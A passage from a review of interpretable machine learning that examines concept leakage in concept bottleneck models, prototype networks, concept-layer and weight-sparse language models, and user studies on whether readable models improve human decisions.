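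The standard CBM also has a 3.6-point gap with species lists, although its label predictor receives only concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of this gap may arise because the label predictor was trained together with the rest of the network, while the probe was trained afterwards on fixed scores. Part of CEM's 7.2-point gap could have the same cause. CEM's two probes were trained in the same way, so comparing them avoids this problem, and the probe trained on vectors still beats the one trained on scores by 5.3 points.

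Rounding the scores doesn't always solve the problem. For models trained on species lists, it lowered the probes' accuracy by less than a point.

### Shrinking the image region behind each score

The probes on scores alone still reach almost 70%, far above 37.5%, so most of the unexplained accuracy is in the scores. Saralajew and colleagues examined four design choices that could explain this: how much of the image each score can use, whether concepts share one internal vector, whether the length of that vector affects the scores, and whether the label loss helps train the concept predictor.

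To vary the first of these, they replaced ResNet50, a standard image network, with BagNet, which computes its features from small square patches. The model compares every patch with a learned pattern for each concept and uses the best match in the image as the concept's score. They trained these models only on concepts, using the species lists, and then measured how well a probe could predict the species from the scores.

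| Region each feature can use | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

The images were 224 × 224 pixels, so a patch of 33 × 33 pixels covers about 2% of the area. Restricting the scores to such patches lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about 5. The resulting species accuracy of 43% is fairly close to the 37.5% that the workers' records support.

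That match is suggestive, but small patches also remove legitimate evidence, such as the shape of a wing or a pattern that runs across the back. With the two smallest patch sizes, species accuracy falls below 37.5% and concept accuracy drops sharply. Some of the 29 points may therefore come from useful visual detail about the concepts, and the experiment can't separate this from leakage.

Joint training, which lets the label loss train the concept predictor, had the opposite effect. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, it raised the probe's accuracy in predicting the species from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

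Sharing one internal vector among all concepts lowered both accuracies, probably because the scoring method compares only the directions of vectors. One shared vector can't point in the directions of several concepts at once.

A separate experiment tested the effect of vector length. In a standard CBM, a concept's score is

length of image vector × length of concept vector × cosine of the angle between them

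A longer image vector can therefore push many scores to extreme values at once, even if the image doesn't match those concepts any better. Removing both lengths from the formula cut the CBM's species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4% but changed concept accuracy by only about one percentage point. The lengths evidently carried a lot of information about the species.

Saralajew and colleagues caution that they didn't test every combination of the four choices. Replacing ResNet50 with BagNet may also change more than the size of the region. They treat the results as evidence about where information enters the scores, not as an exact measure of how many points each choice contributes.

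### Looking at the wrong part of the bird

The model takes each score from one patch at a known location, so we can see where the score came from. CUB also records the positions of body parts such as the beak and tail. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the best-matching patch for a concept was centered within about 34 pixels of the part the concept describes. They counted only photographs in which the part was visible and the model had correctly predicted the concept.

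| Part the concept describes | Trained on species lists | Trained on records for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

The model trained on species lists usually predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head. The head is the best clue to a bird's species, and the species determines the whole list. Training on records for each photograph weakened this shortcut, but the model still rarely found tails and legs.

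The patches therefore limited how much of the image a score could depend on, but didn't ensure that it depended on the right part. Panousis and Marcos point out that this problem is older than CBMs. Earlier systems that recognized objects from their attributes also predicted local or even invisible traits accurately by using the surroundings.

### Blurring the evidence

CEM has no patches to trace, so Saralajew and colleagues tested it by blurring the part of the bird that a concept describes. If the score for "red wing" depends on the wing, blurring the wing should lower the score more than blurring another area would.

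Blurring the relevant body part lowered CEM's concept score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blurring a random area lowered it by about half as much, and blurring an unrelated body part lowered it by almost the same amount. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and a user who watched only the concept scores would see almost no sign of this.

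The model with 33 × 33 patches responded much more strongly, with an average drop of 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1. The two drops are not directly comparable, because the models also use different networks and image versions. The patch model's drop was 0.755 for head concepts and 0.135 for the others, which fits its tendency to focus on the head.

CEM's steady scores are partly a result of its training. When every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, predicting a red wing is correct according to those labels even if the wing is out of sight. The blurring test therefore reveals a problem with the labels as well as with CEM. Blurring may also change some species predictions because the training images included no blurred birds.

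Saralajew and colleagues cite other tests that gave similar results. One found that most concepts in standard CBMs failed a test of location with each of eight image networks. In another, the scores of label-free CBMs kept 87% to 90% of their value after researchers deleted the relevant part of the image.

The 37.5% figure is the most uncertain part of the audit. Saralajew and colleagues treat it as the center of a rough range because the workers' records are noisy. The audit's other tests are stronger evidence of leakage because they don't depend on how accurate those records could be. The audit also covers only one dataset.

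### How a truthful correction can cause a mistake

Suppose a birdwatcher examines a photograph of species B. The score for "striped chest" is 0.91, so the log-odds for species A are 100 × (0.91 − 0.94) = −3, and the model correctly predicts species B. The birdwatcher sees that the chest is definitely striped and changes the score to 1. The log-odds rise to 100 × (1 − 0.94) = +6, and the model now gives species A a probability of 99.8%.

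The birdwatcher was right that the bird has stripes, but the correction made the label wrong because the label predictor had learned that a score above 0.94 means species A. Almudévar and colleagues saw signs of this problem in their experiments, where correcting several concepts sometimes increased a standard CBM's error.

A similar misunderstanding can arise when the scores are exactly 0 or 1. Suppose most photographs of a species show males with red wings, so the species list includes "red wing." A birdwatcher looking at a brown female correctly changes the score to 0. But the label predictor has learned from lists in which every member of the species has red wings, so the correction counts as strong evidence for another species. Saralajew and colleagues found conflicts in both directions between the species lists and the workers' records. In nearly two thirds of these conflicts, the worker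 had seen a concept that the list marked as absent.

Leakage may cause more problems when inputs differ from the training data. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studied corrections on such inputs and found a weakness in current concept models. Espinosa Zarlenga later cited this work as evidence that leakage can severely reduce the benefit of corrections on these inputs.

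### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga nevertheless argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because models with incomplete concepts need it to be accurate. Leakage is benign, in this account, if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** The leaked information covers what the image reveals about the label and the concepts don't.
- **Localization:** The information that a concept provides about the label is in the part of the model that a correction replaces.

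In the sparrow example, an unnamed unit that measures bill length could meet both conditions. It supplies the missing information, and "striped chest" keeps its own score, which a birdwatcher can change without affecting the unit.

These conditions are not enough, because the label predictor may still ignore the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a second label loss, computed with all the concepts set to their true values, much as Marcou and colleagues do. This increased CEM's training time by about 10%.

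The main test used CUB with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 unnamed units and the added loss was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM, and it responded better to corrections. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939.

Espinosa Zarlenga then compared each label predictor's five largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five. Two independent CBMs with different random starting values shared 4.5, while a version with unnamed units but without the added loss shared 2.0 with the independent CBM. So the added loss led the label predictor to rely on nearly the same concepts as a CBM without unnamed units, even though it had 500 other units available.

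In a more surprising experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network without any concept loss, but repeatedly replaced the values of 22 of its units with the true concept values during training and applied the added loss. Those units came to predict the concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, and correcting them improved the network's label predictions. The proposed explanation is that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a concept where the corrections place it is simpler than encoding the same information elsewhere.

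These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins corrections. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be necessary and describe CUB as a dataset with incomplete concepts. They add that nobody can tell whether leakage is benign without knowing where the extra information comes from.

The audit also exposes a gap in the definition of benign leakage, because neither condition restricts which part of the image a score depends on. A score for leg color that the model computes from the head could satisfy both, as long as it matches the recorded label. The supporting measurements have the same weakness if they rely on one list of concepts per species, as is usual on CUB. A model can then get a high concept AUC by recognizing the species, and each simulated correction supplies another item from the species list. Similar weights show that two label predictors use scores with the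 same names, but not that the scores depend on the same visible features.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a partial explanation is still useful. This is a good argument for unnamed units if the named scores are sound, because a designer can measure how much the prediction depends on each. It is weaker for a model like CEM, whose named scores barely changed when the relevant part of the bird disappeared. The added loss might improve those scores, but neither paper tests a model trained with it by blurring parts of the image.

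## Prototype networks and language models built to be readable

Unlike a concept bottleneck model, which needs a person or another model to name its concepts, a prototype network works without named concepts. It compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs and adds up the similarities, so a reader sees matching pairs of pictures. To make language models readable, researchers have tried layers of named concepts and networks with very few connections.

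### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet (prototypical part network). A prototype is a vector that stands for one part of one training image, such as the head of a particular clay-colored sparrow. For the CUB bird photographs, the network has ten prototypes for each of the 200 species. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

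1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors.
2. For each prototype, ProtoPNet computes the squared distance d to each of the 49 vectors and converts it to a similarity, log((d + 1) / (d + ε)), where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.
3. It keeps the highest of the 49 similarities as the prototype's score.
4. For each species, it multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

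Squared distances of 0.02 and 0.31 give similarities of about 3.9 and 1.4. These are close to the scores in one of Chen and colleagues' examples, where a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 for a head of its own species and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. In another example, a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 for a prototype of the head and 4.392 for one of the wing. If both weights are 1, these matches add 10.9 to the total for that species.

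Training has three stages. The first adjusts the image network and the prototypes together, to bring some part of each photograph close to a prototype of its own species and keep the photograph far from the prototypes of other species. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a training photograph of the same species, so that every prototype corresponds to a real image. The third adjusts the weights and pushes those for other species' prototypes toward zero. Without this step, a bird could gain points for one species merely by not resembling another.

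### ProtoPNet's accuracy

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six image networks and compared each version with the ordinary network, using photographs cropped to the bird.

| Image network | Ordinary version | ProtoPNet | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| ResNet34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |
| ResNet152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
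| DenseNet121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |

The average loss is less than one point, which supports the claim that readable image models need not lose much accuracy. But ProtoPNet gained accuracy only on the two weakest networks and lost some on the other four, and the best ordinary network beat the best ProtoPNet by 2.1 points. Rudin, who makes a similar claim about tabular data, is a co-author of the paper.

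Adding together the total scores from three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% that one of the best models of the time reached on cropped photographs. This comparison favors ProtoPNet somewhat, because combining ordinary networks usually improves accuracy too. The combined model also has 30 prototypes per species instead of 10, so there is more to read.

On Chen and colleagues' other dataset, which covered 196 car models, ProtoPNet lost at most 3 points of accuracy. Both datasets are small by current standards, and the comparisons include only networks from the 2010s, so the results don't show how ProtoPNet would compare with current image models.

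### Similar to the network, or to a person

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype models, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable. The final layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two are true by design, but the third has to be tested. A black box still produces the vectors for image parts and prototypes, and two vectors can be close even when the image parts they represent look different to a person.

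This is possible because the first stage of training pulls parts of the same species toward the same prototypes, which helps identify the species, but doesn't measure whether people would find those parts alike. If ProtoPNet matches one striped red wing with another, a birdwatcher may assume that the stripes matter, although the network may have matched only the color, or something in the texture that people don't notice.

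Chen and colleagues report that the training and test patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the head of a black-footed albatross. Some prototypes matched background instead, but an automatic procedure can remove them. The consistent matches are encouraging, but they don't show which property of the head the network used.

The location of a match is uncertain too. ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the image and draws a box around the highest values. Each cell covers about 2% of the image, but its vector can depend on most of the image. Saralajew and colleagues note that the grid in a deep network doesn't necessarily line up with the image. A box around the head therefore doesn't prove that the head produced the match.

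Researchers have tried several repairs. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) explains what the finished prototypes respond to. This may tell the birdwatcher whether color or stripes mattered, but it is a post-hoc explanation, which ProtoPNet was supposed to make unnecessary. Saralajew and colleagues describe other repairs, including extra training losses that align the grid with the image and prototypes computed on separate image parts. They note that these methods encourage a score to depend on the right place but don't guarantee it. Even their own small patches, whose location is known, often fell on the wrong part of the bird.

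### Concept bottlenecks for classifying text

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, add a concept layer to an existing language model. They call the result a CB-LLM. For a task such as deciding whether a restaurant review is positive or negative, they train it as follows:

1. Ask ChatGPT for concepts that are typical of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews.
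2. Score every training text for every concept with a sentence embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors.
3. Correct these scores using the true class of the text. Set a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different class.
4. Train the language model and its concept layer to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. Train a sparse weighted sum that predicts the class from the concept layer, after replacing negative values with zero.

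The second step makes it practical to score large datasets. Earlier methods queried a language model about every pair of text and concept, which would take about 267 million queries for DBpedia's 560,000 texts and 476 concepts. The embedding model scored the whole dataset in about 1.6 hours.

The table compares the CB-LLM with an ordinary model built on the same base, RoBERTa.

| Dataset | Ordinary model | CB-LLM without step 3 | CB-LLM |
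|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| AG News (news topics) | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

The CB-LLM nearly matches the ordinary model, but only after step 3, which adds 3.6 points on average. That step may remove mistakes made by the embedding model, but it also makes the concept labels depend on the correct class. If a review praises the lobster but is negative overall, step 3 sets "amazing flavors" to zero, even though the review mentions them. As with the species lists for CUB, training then rewards the language model for predicting the class first and setting every concept from the other class to zero.

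One of Sun and colleagues' examples suggests that the model isn't fully readable. It classified a review as negative because of high prices. When they removed the concept "overpriced," the prediction became positive because two other concepts, "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes," now dominated, so those concepts had already been active. Removing "overpriced" changed 2,726 test predictions from negative to positive, and a separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews did complain about prices. The concept therefore affected mostly the right reviews, though the other 21% is a sizable share.

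In a CB-LLM, a reader can check how each concept contributes to the class but not how the language model computed the concept scores. *Concept Layers* (2025) adds that CB-LLMs depend on an outside language model for their concepts, must be built separately for each task, and have a bottleneck only at the last layer.

### Concept bottlenecks for writing text

A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and no list of concepts covers everything needed for that choice. Sun and colleagues therefore add a side channel of unnamed units alongside the concept layer. The model scores every possible next token using a weighted sum of both.

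To keep the unnamed units from replacing the concepts, training adds an adversary, a small classifier that tries to predict the concept from those units. The units are trained so that the classifier gives every concept equal probability. The classifier only computes a weighted sum, so it could still miss information encoded in a more complicated form.

They tested this on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The concepts were the datasets' own labels, between 2 and 14 per dataset. To steer the model, they set one concept to 100 and the others to zero, generated text, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class.

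| Dataset | Labels | Steering success without adversary | Steering success with adversary | Perplexity, ordinary model | Perplexity, CB-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 57% | 82% | 84.7 | 116.2 |
| Yelp | 2 | 69% | 95% | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| AG News | 4 | 52% | 85% | 12.5 | 18.3 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 21% | 76% | 41.5 | 37.6 |

The adversary clearly made the concepts more effective. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model, in this case the original Llama 3, predicts the generated text. A perplexity of 13 means predicting each token was, on average, about as hard as guessing among 13 equally likely tokens. Sun and colleagues consider the two models' perplexities similar, because clumsy text can score around 500. But the CB-LLM's perplexity is twice as high on Yelp and also higher on two of the other three datasets.

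The experiments show that a few broad concepts can steer an 8-billion-parameter model toward a topic or tone. They don't test whether the model keeps its general knowledge or problem-solving ability, so they can't show how far it is from frontier models in those areas. Unnamed units supply most of the information needed to form a sentence, so a reader who sees that "sports" is active still doesn't know why the model chose a particular word.

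### Transformers with most weights set to zero

Another approach makes the network's own connections readable. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually search a trained network for a circuit, a small group of units and connections that performs one task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead train the network so that its circuits are small from the start (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). Their models predict Python code.

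Some language models are made easier to read by keeping only the largest weights in each weight matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. The share of weights kept shrinks gradually, and in the sparsest models about 1 in 1,000 remains. A unit that can draw on only a few others is less able to combine many properties, which reduces superposition.

An algorithm finds circuits using 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, it searches for the smallest set of units that still does the task well when every other unit is frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

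The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (units, or the points where layers read and write numbers) and 9 connections. It works in two steps:

1. At the opening quotation mark, an early layer computes two numbers. One is positive for any quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second number from it. A positive number makes the double mark more likely, and a negative number makes the single mark more likely.

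A person can follow every step of this circuit, unlike the attention maps of an ordinary transformer. There is also good evidence that the circuit is faithful. The model can still do the task when only the circuit is active, and it does much worse when Gao and colleagues disable the circuit and leave the rest of the network running.

Another circuit led to a testable prediction. One model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. In a simplified version, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, while two among 100 tokens give 0.02. If this explanation is right, the model should treat a long nested list as a simple one. The complete model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A merely plausible explanation probably would not have predicted such a specific error.

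These successes cover only a few simple tasks. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, which took a researcher about a day each. For the third task, tracking whether a variable holds a string or a set, they could describe the algorithm but found the circuit less cleanly separated from the rest of the network. They also acknowledge that freezing units at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

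*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights in one of these coding models and in a sparse model trained on simple stories. It found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, a much larger share than in ordinary models.

### The price of sparsity

For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and better predictions, but the computation it needs rises quickly. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both in training and in use.

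Much of this inefficiency comes from the hardware. AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights don't form such blocks. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Better programs could make sparse models more efficient, but Gao and colleagues think they can never be as efficient as ordinary ones.

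They had not scaled past tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. One of their goals is to build a series of readable models up to the capability of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Even if they succeed, those models will be many years behind the best current ones. The circuits in a model that capable might also be too large for anyone to follow, even if every connection were readable.

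Sparse models might still help people understand ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a small ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate internal values between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type. A second example worked less well, and they call these results preliminary.

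### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs has built a concept layer into a larger language model from the beginning of training. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announces a model with 8 billion parameters that can generate several tokens together. Before it chooses its output, it splits its internal values into three parts:

- about 33,000 named concepts, which it learned from labeled text
- about 100,000 "discovered" concepts, which it learned without labels
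- a residual for everything else

Each possible token's score is a sum of contributions from these parts, so a reader can list the concepts that raised or lowered it. A user can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

According to Guide Labs, more than 84% of the contribution to tokens comes from concepts, and removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. The second result suggests that the model doesn't rely mainly on the residual. But the 84% includes discovered concepts, which outnumber named concepts by three to one. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) identifies some of the discovered concepts after training, including one for British spelling and one for broken text encoding. A discovered concept has no name until someone investigates it, so a large contribution from such concepts doesn't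 by itself make a prediction readable.

Guide Labs also reports an average AUC of 96.2% for detecting the named concepts in new text. That score doesn't rule out concept leakage. Most of the network also comes before the concept layer, and a reader can't follow the computation in that part.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the technical report on Steerling-8B, states that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. Guide Labs says that Steerling-8B beats Llama 2 7B, from 2023. This is a much larger test than the sparse transformers offer, but small models are a modest standard, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable. The comparison also can't show how much the concept layer reduces the model's ability, which would require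 training the same network on the same data without the layer.

### Outside tests of Steerling-8B

All of these figures come from the developer, Guide Labs. It released the model and the code to run it, but not the training code, so outsiders can test the model more easily than they can reproduce it.

In a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B*, one commenter objected, without testing the claim, that training a model to match labeled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The objection seems too strong, because the concepts feed directly into the token scores and removing the residual changed little.

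*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports an outside test of Steerling-8B that replaced the model's concept scores with chosen values and compared its answers with and without the change. The paper also tested other methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model from Alibaba. It concludes that such methods can't correct a language model's errors, even when the internal representations are nearly perfect. If this holds more widely, a user who can see a concept and change its score still may not be able to fix a wrong answer that way.

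Part of the difficulty may be that the test doesn't suit the model. Guide Labs released Steerling-8B as a base model, without training it to follow instructions. The Qwen model had received such training, and the study gave both models the same instructions. The study also describes Steerling-8B's 33,732 named concepts as medical, but Guide Labs' examples include general ones such as an analytical tone. A failed correction could therefore mean that the concept layer doesn't control the answer, that the model handles instructions poorly, or that no named concept fits the error.

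## Whether readable models improve human decisions

Suppose the lender's clerk sees a model's prediction before making the final decision on each loan. Being able to read the model could help her predict its output for a new applicant, notice when the output is wrong, or make more accurate decisions. One ability doesn't guarantee the others. For example, if she knows that the model adds 0.8 to the log-odds of default for each missed payment, she can calculate its output and still fail to notice that the bank recorded the missed payments by mistake.

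To measure the value of readability, researchers have to compare the decisions of people who see a readable model with those of people who see only its predictions. If the comparison group has no model at all, any improvement may come from the predictions alone.

### Apartment prices with visible and hidden coefficients

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices in one New York neighborhood. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Some used a linear model with two features (bathrooms and square footage), and others used one with eight. Some saw the coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only the prediction. The two models gave the same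 rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so differences between the groups had to come from how the model appeared on the screen.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. They practiced on ten apartments, learned the actual price of each, and then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

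People who saw two coefficients predicted the model's output best, while those who saw eight did worst, behind even those who saw none. The larger model is still simulatable in principle, but the participants apparently didn't simulate it well.

On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two coefficients followed the model's predictions about as closely as people who had the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients. People with a model were more accurate on average than people without one, but less accurate than the model.

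### Mistakes that visible coefficients didn't expose

The twelfth apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raise its prediction by $700,000, to a price that is far too high. People who could see the coefficient had the information they needed to notice this, but on average they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't see the coefficient. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

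Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. The numbers on the screen may have distracted people from the apartment itself. People who could simulate the model had also just entered a high guess of its prediction, which may have raised their own estimate.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and later saw their own estimate beside its prediction. People who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, 800 people skipped guessing the model's prediction, and some of them saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but made no significant difference when there was one. Since the harm returned without the guessing step, distraction seems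 the better explanation.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate first, and hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them. Only the warning was tested directly.

The experiments tested one kind of model and included no experts. In one case, though, reading a model did help to find its mistakes. The researchers chose the odd apartments after noticing the large coefficient for bathrooms. Like the doctors who studied the pneumonia model's curves, they were examining the model itself, without also having to decide a series of cases.

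### How many concepts people will read

If eight coefficients are too many for most people, a concept bottleneck model (CBM) with 112 concepts may be unusable. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how people cope with longer lists. Each of the 125 participants looked at ten photographs. Most participants also had a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, such as "bed" or "sofa," and marked the ones they saw. A weighted sum of the marked concepts gave each of four scene types a score, and participants had to work out which type an existing scene classifier had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images for each type instead of a concept list.

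| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Share of the concepts present that people marked | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | |
| Classifier's output predicted correctly | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last row uses the highest-scoring scene as the person's prediction. The researchers used only photographs for which the correct concepts lead to the classifier's answer, so someone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The shortfall of about 35 points therefore comes entirely from mistakes in marking concepts. The lead over example images is small relative to the spread in individual scores (standard deviations of 22 to 30 points).

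Participants then saw how often explanations of different lengths matched the classifier and chose the length they preferred. About 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64, the longest option. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32.

The usual concept set for the CUB bird photographs has 112 concepts. People shown 32 concepts took about 1.4 seconds to judge each one, and at that speed judging all 112 would take more than two and a half minutes per photograph. A user who only reads the model's scores would be faster, and specialists who know the concepts well might manage more of them. Designers can also shorten the list for each prediction. The label-free CBM uses a sparse label predictor, which already brings its list close to the limit.

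### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of CBMs as decision aids in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* They limited their models to six concepts, partly because of Ramaswamy and colleagues' results. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request." In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed, using concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat."

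The researchers assigned each participant to one of four levels of support: no model, the model's label only, the label with its concepts, or the label with concepts that the participant could switch on or off to see whether the label changed. Everyone classified ten items and got no feedback. The model always classified eight of the ten correctly.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
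| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of support improved accuracy significantly, with no significant difference between them, so concepts produced no clear overall gain beyond the label. They may still have helped people catch errors. When the model was wrong, people who saw concepts they couldn't edit were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

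On sparrows, both groups with concepts were significantly more accurate than people without support, while the label-only group was not. But neither concept group was significantly more accurate than the label-only group, which is the comparison that isolates the effect of the concepts. Most of the gain came from photographs that the model classified correctly. On these, people were right 74% of the time without support, 85% with the label, and 89% to 90% with concepts. On the photographs that the model got wrong, no two groups differed significantly.

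The sparrow study tested the CBM under favorable conditions. Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the concept labels by hand, which avoided the problem of CUB's species-wide labels. Concepts will often be less reliable in ordinary use.

In both studies, people who saw concepts did slightly better than the model's 80%, but the researchers had set that figure by choosing the items. On the full set of test emails, the model was right 92.3% of the time. If people who saw concepts had responded to its right and wrong answers as they did in the email study, they would have been right about 85% of the time on that set, less often than the model alone. This estimate is rough because the study used a selected group of emails, including many difficult ones.

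### People who never edited a concept

About a third of the people with editable concepts never changed one (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study). Excluding them made no difference to the email results. In the sparrow study, excluding them raised the group's accuracy from 83% to 86%. This was significantly higher than the label-only group's 79%, but only just (p = 0.049, with the usual cutoff at 0.05).

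That comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups. People who edit concepts may also look more carefully at the birds, and nobody can identify and remove the less careful third of the label-only group. The published figures give this concern some support. The group that could edit concepts averaged 83% overall, so its members who never edited must have averaged about 77%. They saw the same kind of information as the group with non-editable concepts, which averaged 82%, so they may have been less attentive or less able to begin with.

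Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains everything, because excluding the same kind of participants in the email study produced no gain. Their doubt is reasonable, but careful attention might matter more on an unfamiliar task with visible clues than on emails. A better test would randomly assign some participants to review every concept before answering.

Another problem with the sample probably biased the results against the CBM. The researchers excluded 38% of the people who started the sparrow study, mostly for failing attention checks. Of those who failed, 130 had no support, 38 had only the label, 19 had concepts and 9 had editable concepts. If the checks measured attention, the exclusions left unusually attentive people in the first two groups, which would make the benefit of concepts look smaller than it was.

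People were more likely to edit concepts that the model had got wrong. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of these and 5% of the concepts it had got right. For emails, where even the researchers often disagreed about which concepts were present, the figures were 22% and 9%. On sparrows, participants were right 88% of the time when they edited at least one concept and 79% when they edited none. On emails, editing made no significant difference to accuracy.

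Even so, people left two thirds of the wrong sparrow concepts uncorrected, although the photographs were chosen so that everyone could see those concepts. Koh and colleagues' simulated corrections therefore show only what perfectly reliable users could achieve.

### Trust and confidence

Neither study found that concepts made people trust the model more. Trust, averaged over eight questions, did not differ significantly between the three groups that had a model. People who edited concepts agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice, with medians of 3.5 against 4 for emails and 4 against 5 for sparrows on a seven-point scale. This was one of the eight questions, and the difference depends on leaving out the people who never edited.

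Lower trust can be reasonable. Someone who has seen the model miss an obvious striped chest has good reason to rate it lower, and should trust it less if such errors affect its labels. But people may also start rejecting correct labels. An exploratory analysis of the sparrow study found signs of this in the group that couldn't edit concepts. Participants in that group seemed less likely to accept a correct label as the number of wrong concepts rose, a pattern absent in the group that could edit them. The evidence is weak because the trend in the first group was not significant by itself.

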